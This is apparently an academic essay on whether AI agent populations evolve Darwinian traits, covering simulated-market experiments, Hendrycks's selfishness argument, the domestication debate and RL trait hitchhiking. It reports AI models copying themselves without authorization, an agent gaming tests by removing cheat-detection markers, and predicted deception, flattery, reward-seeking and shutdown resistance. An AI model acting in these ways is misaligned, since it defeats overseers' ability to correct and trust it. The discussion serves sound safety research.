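Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed cooperation in three of the five runs. In those three runs, the first generation donated 50 to 54 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. GPT-4o agents became slightly less cooperative in all five runs. Several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents began to cooperate and then stopped.

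It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. In the most successful Claude run, the survivors tended to be the more generous agents in six of the generations, compared with two in the most successful GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this mutation bias might explain some of the difference between the models. The bias would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation.

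Parentage is also blurred, because all the newcomers in a generation had the same six parents. Any differences among them came from chance or from their own reasoning. A generous survivor could raise the average generosity of the next generation, but no newcomer descended from it alone.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave each new agent a single parent and added a control without selection. In each run, 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. They differed only in their prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged one unit for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program removed it and picked a parent for its replacement at random from the five most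 profitable survivors. Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote that parent's prompt "with variation" for the new agent. In the control, two agents chosen at random left each round, and any remaining agent could be a replacement's parent.

The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
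|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The control, which had no selection, addresses the problem Vallinder and Hughes left open. Its accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, which suggests that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more elaborate, but ten runs were too few to rule out chance. The market with fines still ended 27 points above the control, and the market with token charges ended 57 points below it. Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute the longer answers in the market with fines to selection, because the difference in token use between that market and the control could be due to chance.

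Luck alone eliminated an average of 13 of the 20 founding lineages in the control runs, where no prompt had any advantage. But a single founder's descendants took over the whole population in eight of the ten runs with token charges, and in none of the control runs.

Accuracy collapsed in the market with token charges because the model calculates better when it writes out its working, so prompts that saved tokens also caused mistakes. Nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers. One prompt that survived to the end began "You are a silent calculator". Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts received the payment rules or the agents' results, so no agent could have planned this. On Godfrey-Smith's cultural axes, comprehension of the market was as low as it could be.

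### What the experimenters set by hand

| Parameter | Vallinder and Hughes | Pilgrim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| H | Every newcomer reads all six survivors' strategies | Every newcomer gets a rewritten copy of one parent's prompt |
| V | Random sampling, and an instruction to modify the advice | Random sampling, and an instruction to rewrite the prompt |
| C | Not set directly or measured | Not set directly or measured |
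| S | Same model for all, but success also depends on partners | Same model and problem for all, and no contact between agents |
| α | Six of 12 places open up each generation | A place opens up only when an agent goes bankrupt |
| Directedness | Agents know the goal and design their strategies | Experimenters set the payments, and agents know nothing of them |

Sonnet 4.6 could have kept most of each prompt's meaning or very little of it, so the experimenters did not fix the exact value of H in the simulated markets. They did guarantee that each birth had one known parent, which makes it possible to trace lineages.

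Agents in the markets competed to reproduce but not to survive, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. An agent's bankruptcy depended only on its own balance, and no agent could take customers from another. But when a place became free, only one parent could fill it with its offspring.

Pilgrim and colleagues present their design as one set of sufficient conditions for evolution. The design cannot show how often deployed agents meet those conditions. A company that wants a better prompt may combine ideas from several sources and know why each works, which would make its agents more like the strategists that Vallinder and Hughes studied.

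### Can an agent system become a lineage?

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to ask this question as well as the usual one about how capable a model is. Their letter responds to Müller and colleagues, who distinguish between breeding and ecosystems. Rana and Singh find the distinction useful but hard to enforce without measurable thresholds. They list five properties that an assessment should cover at minimum.

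| Property | What it might include | Nearest part of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Creating new instances | Reproduction, which all five parameters presuppose |
| Heritable persistence | Prompts, memories, tools, code | H |
| Mechanisms of variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging | V |
| Selection pressures | Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, evasion | Differences in reproductive success |
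| Environmental access | Browsers, cloud resources, robots | How far reproduction needs outside machinery, and how rich the environment is |

The match with H is loose because a memory can persist for years in one agent without passing faithfully to another. The list omits continuity (C), so it would not distinguish a system in which small edits have small effects from one in which almost any edit breaks the agent. It also omits S and α. Even under strong selection pressure, selection would produce little if agents succeeded or failed mostly because of which customers they happened to get. The five properties also don't cover how many parents a trait has or how far people direct the process.

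The simulated markets would fail two of the five checks. A program created each new agent, so the agents could not replicate on their own, and their only tool was for submitting answers. The agents' prompts still evolved. Autonomous replication and access to the outside world seem to matter more for whether people can stop a system than for whether it evolves.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges and other components. They would also make release depend on conditions such as a ban on unsupervised self-deployment, the ability of developers to revoke variants, and shutdown tests. Most of these conditions are prohibitions or precautions, and none sets a threshold for how much heredity or variation a system may have.

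Lineage records would be very useful for measuring H where each prompt has one parent. To trace the cheating in Vaid's teams, they would also need to include which submissions each agent had read before writing its own. The cheating spread through a file of teammates' work while every agent kept the same weights and instructions, so a record of only the weights and instructions would have shown no change.

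## What a population's position predicts about the traits it evolves

Rana and Singh's list would help regulators judge whether an agent system can evolve, but not what it would evolve into. The best-known prediction about this comes from Hendrycks (2023), who wrote in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential AI agents will be selfish. He thinks we can predict this without knowing how future AI will work, just as people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity.

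### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has two premises. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.

Hendrycks's argument for the second premise starts from Lewontin's conditions. AI agents will vary because an army, a company and a private user want different things from them. They will resemble earlier agents because developers adapt old versions and agents imitate one another. Even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier architectures and datasets. People will also copy some agents more than others. Hendrycks's requirement for resemblance is looser than Godfrey-Smith's test for a parent. Later versions need only resemble earlier ones, so two models that merely share training data would pass.

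Hendrycks argues that competition could make selection dominant, which meeting the conditions alone does not do. In his scenario, a company whose agent has made no mistakes for a year stops checking its work, because checking costs money and rival companies have stopped. Companies then give agents vaguer goals and more power, and eventually agents develop the next agents. Human intentions have less influence on each generation, and a generation might last only minutes. Hendrycks allows that worldwide coordination could prevent this.

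Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would spread more slowly. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options and a few others, so it will sometimes earn more, and rivals will copy it. Hendrycks expects deception, the pursuit of power and resistance to shutdown to spread in the same way. Animals do evolve altruism in special circumstances, for instance towards relatives or partners who return favours, but he doubts that these circumstances would lead highly capable AIs to help people.

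Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He often counts an AI that takes over someone's job as behaving selfishly, even if it does exactly what its owner wants. He also lists real usefulness among the traits that help an AI spread. An AI could therefore be selfish in his sense and perfectly obedient. To conclude that such an AI would resist control, one has to show that resistance would help it spread, which depends on who decides which AIs are copied.

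### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild, whereas the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from wild organisms, which nobody bred. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference does not affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it is decisive for which traits spread.

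In their view, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. People have bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. AI is domesticated too, because developers choose which models to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. Developers also have reasons to reject models that deceive or seek power, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

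Boudry and Friederich also point to the large designed leaps in AI development and the borrowing between lineages. These are reasons to doubt that selection will build elaborate traits step by step, but they have little bearing on whether the traits that do spread will be docile or selfish.

A domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select the AI that kills most effectively. Boudry and Friederich conclude only that selection will not make AI selfish by default.

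Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an intelligent AI might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness to pass. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what Hendrycks set out to explain. This reply works against an origin explanation of selfishness, but not against a distribution explanation. If selfishness first arose for some other reason, such as a flaw in training, selection that could not detect it would not remove it. Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe in this way, but they would not call it Darwinian unless the selfishness had built up gradually over many generations.

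Boudry and Friederich answer the argument from competition by arguing that some dangerous technologies became safer in competitive markets. Airlines competed on safety because passengers wanted it, and regulators demanded it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, legal settlements over the security failures contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. They grant that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and even its designers do not fully understand how it works. But breeders before modern genetics did not understand their animals and crops either. Their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when a potato variety turned poisonous, but they did not favour selfishness.

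The comparison with airlines does not cover Hendrycks's law-breaking agent. Passengers want safe planes because a crash would kill them. A company that uses a law-breaking agent may profit while other people are harmed, so its preferences as a customer do not protect those people. Laws and liability might protect them, if someone can detect what the agent did.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems might go feral, as domesticated animals do when they escape and breed without human control. If AI systems copied themselves with variation and competed for computing power and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect much of what Hendrycks predicts, including resistance to being switched off.

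### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more worried in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). Their distinction between breeding and ecosystems is nearly the same as Boudry and Friederich's between domestication and ferality. They argue that in ecosystems even very simple replicators reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and deception, as Tierra's programs did, and they think current techniques are moving AI in that direction. The result could be a major transition, a change in the kinds of thing that evolve, like the origin of animals from single cells. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight of these in nearly four billion years.

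Critics of the comparison with domestication object that it assumes centralized control. Users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions of an open-weight model spread, which to these critics looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Selection also continues after a model leaves its developer. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select the versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may select those that get past filters.

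Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and breeds without a common plan, and often without a conscious one. In his view, the varied aims of the people selecting AIs make it less likely that AIs will all become selfish, just as dogs have not all become the same. If someone selects an AI for its power to hold attention, the harm comes from that person's desire for profit. The same motive explains why tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, without any need for blind evolution.

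However, people with different aims can select for the same thing, since most platforms want attention and most criminals want to avoid detection. Intentions matter for assigning blame, but less for predicting what an AI will do. An AI that evades filters is equally hard to control whether a criminal selected it for this or nobody did. Selection by people can also produce results that no one wanted, such as the wrong answers in the simulated market that charged agents for tokens.

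### Testing, deception and precaution

Boudry made his arguments in a PNAS commentary, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it that July in *Reply to Boudry*. They had already warned that breeding AI for cognitive capacity could weaken human control. In the reply, they add that more useful systems tend to be less controllable, so people may give up control without deciding to.

They also expect that people will be able to judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that people will have only behaviour to judge by, but observes that until recently all breeders chose animals by how the animals looked and acted, knowing nothing of genes.

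The scale at which AI models are used makes this precedent less reassuring. Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one task in a million. A developer who tries 10,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure, but a billion tasks in use would produce about a thousand failures. A model with the fault and one without it would usually get the same test results, so selection could not favour the safer one. Every copy of a model also has the same defect from the start, whereas a defect in one dog affects that dog and perhaps its puppies.

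Boudry argues that the word "deception" implies an interest. A moth whose wings mimic something else does not know it is deceiving predators, but the genes for the pattern become more common when the deception works. He sees nothing comparable in a language model, because once it is in use, its future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. It produces deceptive text because it learned from people who sometimes deceive. Müller and colleagues answer that deception, whatever its origin, gives an AI leverage over people and could help it gain further abilities.

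Boudry says that the kind of feedback that would help deceptive models survive is missing, which is hard to reconcile with his argument that developers retrain models that deceive. If developers act on the deception they notice, undetected deception helps a model survive. This does not show that deception has built up over generations of models, and Boudry is right that nobody has demonstrated this.

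Müller and colleagues think the danger is close. In tests, AI models have already copied themselves to other machines without authorization. Müller and colleagues do not attribute this copying to evolution, but they think it could lead to an ecosystem. That would also require heritable variation, which exact copies lack. They had earlier asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had undergone selection in wild animals for a very long time, while people have always controlled the reproduction of AI. Müller and colleagues reply that their point was instead that stricter rules could have closed off the known routes by which such viruses reach people.

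They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against irreversible harm. Boudry thinks this principle leaves out the harm that precaution causes. His example is opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels and so caused many deaths from air pollution. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues go further in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, calling for central human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

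### How Darwinian is the process, and whom does it serve?

How closely a population resembles the paradigm cases does not settle what its members must do to have descendants, though participants in the debate often assume it does. The table shows how weakly the two can be related.

| Population | Resemblance to paradigm cases | What success depends on | What tends to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in Tierra | Close | Copying oneself before the reaper comes | Efficiency, parasitism, cheating |
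| Dogs under breeders | Close | Pleasing the breeder | Gentleness, or aggression in fighting dogs |
| Cells in a tumour | Partial, and only while the body lives | Multiplying faster than neighbours | Growth that harms the body |
| One developer's models | Weak | The developer's tests and plans | What the tests and plans favour |
| AIs that design their own successors | Weak | The designing AI's aims | What suits those aims |

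A population's position in Darwinian space is a poor guide to how selfish its members become. Dogs and Tierra's programs are close together, since both have reliable heredity and plenty of variation, but dogs have become gentle while Tierra has filled with parasites. Tumour cells are further from the paradigm cases than dogs are, yet they are much more selfish.

A population's position helps predict how complex a trait selection can build. If an AI's method of avoiding shutdown had twenty parts, each useful only once the others were nearly complete, selection could assemble it only with high H (faithful inheritance), a good supply of variation and a fairly smooth fitness landscape. A simple tendency, such as agreeing with users, can spread in one round of selection in almost any population. But an intelligent agent could work out all twenty parts by reasoning, so a position far from the paradigm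 region limits what selection can build without necessarily limiting what the AI can do.

### Is directedness the same kind of axis?

Boudry and Friederich call directedness the most important dimension on which AI differs from paradigm cases. We can test whether it belongs beside H or C by changing it while holding the five main parameters fixed. Suppose foxes catch the slowest rabbits in one field, and a farmer in another field removes exactly the rabbits that foxes would have caught. The same rabbits have offspring in both fields, so the Price equation gives the same result. After many generations, both populations could have the same long legs. Lowering H would change the result even if the same rabbits had offspring, as it did for the four base models.

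Directed selection alone does not seem to make a population less Darwinian. Boudry and Friederich write that human intention in choosing parents makes no difference to the process of natural selection. The result depends on the criterion a farmer uses to choose the parents, and the farmer could use a different one next year.

Foresight can still affect selection. A breeder may keep an animal that is worse now because its descendants will be better, and so take a population across a valley in the fitness landscape that would stop undirected selection. The population then depends less on a high C. This is a reason to record foresight when estimating C, but it doesn't make foresight the opposite of Darwinian evolution.

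The case for including directed variation on the scale is stronger. When mutations are undirected, the gradual accumulation of helpful ones explains how an eye could arise. But if an engineer designs a complete camera and a company puts it on sale, selection explains at most why the camera became common. The more designers know about which changes will work, the less selection contributes to the origin of anything new, and Godfrey-Smith's paradigm cases are supposed to explain such origins.

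We can't tell whom a process serves from either kind of directedness. The author of a computer virus, for example, directs its variation very well. Boudry and Friederich also consider AIs that leave human control and then plan their own evolution. They stress that this would differ from blind selection, and suggest that such AIs would have little reason to submit to blind selection. But an AI that planned its evolution around its own survival could be as dangerous as one that blind selection had made selfish. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Any assessment of an AI population should include both, though they don't measure how Darwinian the population is.

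### How fast populations adapt

Lo and Zhao compare populations that adapt by natural selection alone with populations that also learn or search. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, which could be sowing early and sowing late. Each year favours one action for everybody. Those who chose it have m offspring and the others have none. If members of a lineage sow early with probability f, and early sowing succeeds with probability p, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation is

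log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

A lineage's long-run growth rate is highest when the share of the time it sows early, f, equals the share of years in which early sowing succeeds, p. If early sowing succeeds in 60 per cent of years, the lineage that grows fastest sows early 60 per cent of the time. A lineage that always sowed early would do well until the first year that favoured late sowing, when it would die out.

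Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by doing anything else:

R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p changes from 0.4 to 0.6, a lineage that still sows early 40 per cent of the time has a regret of about 0.081. Over the long run, it therefore grows about 8 per cent less per generation than a lineage that has adjusted.

Lo and Zhao's three kinds of evolution differ in how the population recovers. In Darwinian evolution, each individual's behaviour is fixed, and the population improves only as a lineage that already has the right behaviour displaces the rest. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, which closes a fixed share λ of the gap to the right behaviour in each generation. In agent-directed evolution, individuals generate n variants of their behaviour before learning. Each variant closes a random share of the gap,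 up to a maximum ρ that is lower for harder problems. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and learning starts from that variant.

The table shows the average number of generations in simulations where one individual in 10,000 had the right behaviour at the start, λ was 0.1 and ρ was 0.5.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
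|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the right behaviour starts out rare. With an advantage of 0.081 per generation, the adapted lineage needs about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Learners avoid this delay because they improve the lineage that is already common.

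Lamarckian evolution has the higher long-run rate only if learning is effective enough. The condition is

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

where Δ is the regret of the old behaviour. Here the threshold is 0.078, so a λ of 0.1 just passes. If learning closed only 5 per cent of the gap in each generation, natural selection would have the higher long-run rate. The learners would still get down to 1 per cent of the initial regret first, in about 45 generations, because of their head start.

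Agent-directed evolution always beats Lamarckian evolution in this model, partly because Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction, that the evaluator never makes a mistake, and that search adds to learning instead of replacing some of it. More variants always help, but each adds less than the one before, so if variants use resources, there is a best number. With the settings above, if each variant used a tenth of the resources of a generation's learning, three per generation would use the least in total.

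The model also leaves out mutation, so a behaviour that nobody has at the start can never appear through Darwinian evolution. Because behaviour is a single number between 0 and 1, the results show how fast it adjusts, but not how complex adaptations arise. They do show that a population far from the paradigm region can change very quickly, since agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three and the least Darwinian by Boudry and Friederich's standard.

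### Searching for the wrong thing

Lo and Zhao then consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose the best frequency of early sowing is still 0.6, but the evaluator's target is 0.3. Variants that move from 0.4 towards 0.3 get better scores, and the agents keep them. Measured against the evaluator's target, regret falls towards zero as fast as it would with a correct target, but true regret rises from 0.081 to 0.192. Generating more variants only gets the lineage to 0.3 sooner. Their real example is an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by removing the markers that testers used to detect made-up tool use.

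If a lineage with the right behaviour survives, natural selection eventually corrects the error, because that lineage has more descendants whatever the evaluator prefers. Small errors take the longest to correct. With a target of 0.5, the misled lineage ends up with a regret of 0.020, and a rival that starts at one in 10,000 needs about 460 generations to reach half the population, compared with about 1,800 for a target of 0.55.

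Natural selection helps here only because Lo and Zhao define the right behaviour as the one that leaves the most descendants. Hendrycks fears that what leaves the most descendants will be bad for people. Suppose the two actions are breaking a rule and keeping it. The environment favours breaking it 60 per cent of the time, and careful developers train their agents to break it only 30 per cent of the time. The same equations apply, but the evaluator's target is now the better one, and natural selection slowly undoes the developers' training.

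*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies the same growth model to an agent that must choose between two objectives and whose copies survive according to how users reward them. For example, finishing a task may sometimes require breaking a rule of conduct. If users reward finishing the task nine times in ten and following the rule the other time, selection favours agents that finish the task nine times in ten. In this model, selection favours the behaviour users reward, which may differ from what they would say they want.

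### Unwanted traits within training

A trait can also spread while engineers train a single model, even if they never reward that trait. In reinforcement learning, one can treat the answers a model might give as the population, and measure an answer's success by how much training raises its probability. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the model flatters the user in 60 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the others. Engineers reward only correctness, and training raises the share of correct answers to 90 per cent. If nothing else changes, the share of answers that flatter the user rises from 50 per cent to 58 per cent (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58). Biologists call this hitchhiking when it happens to genes.

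*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small artificial model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the researchers made a second trait more or less common among the better actions. The trait spread when its correlation with quality was positive and declined when the correlation was negative. A reconstruction from the Price equation matched the observed changes. If no action had the trait at the start, training could not make it appear, which is the limit de Vries saw in selection.

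*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. If the method works on the largest models, engineers could trace an unwanted trait to the part of training that favours it and change that part, instead of punishing the trait whenever they notice it.

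One trait that worries these researchers is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a high score and does that. Their framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. A trick that works on one kind of task is reinforced only when that task comes up, so it gains little when there are a hundred kinds. Working out what will score well can be reinforced on all of them. In the simpler model, reward-seeking can outcompete other strategies even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough.

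This kind of training is highly directed because engineers choose the tasks and write the rewards. They may add variety to make a model more capable, and unintentionally favour reward-seeking.
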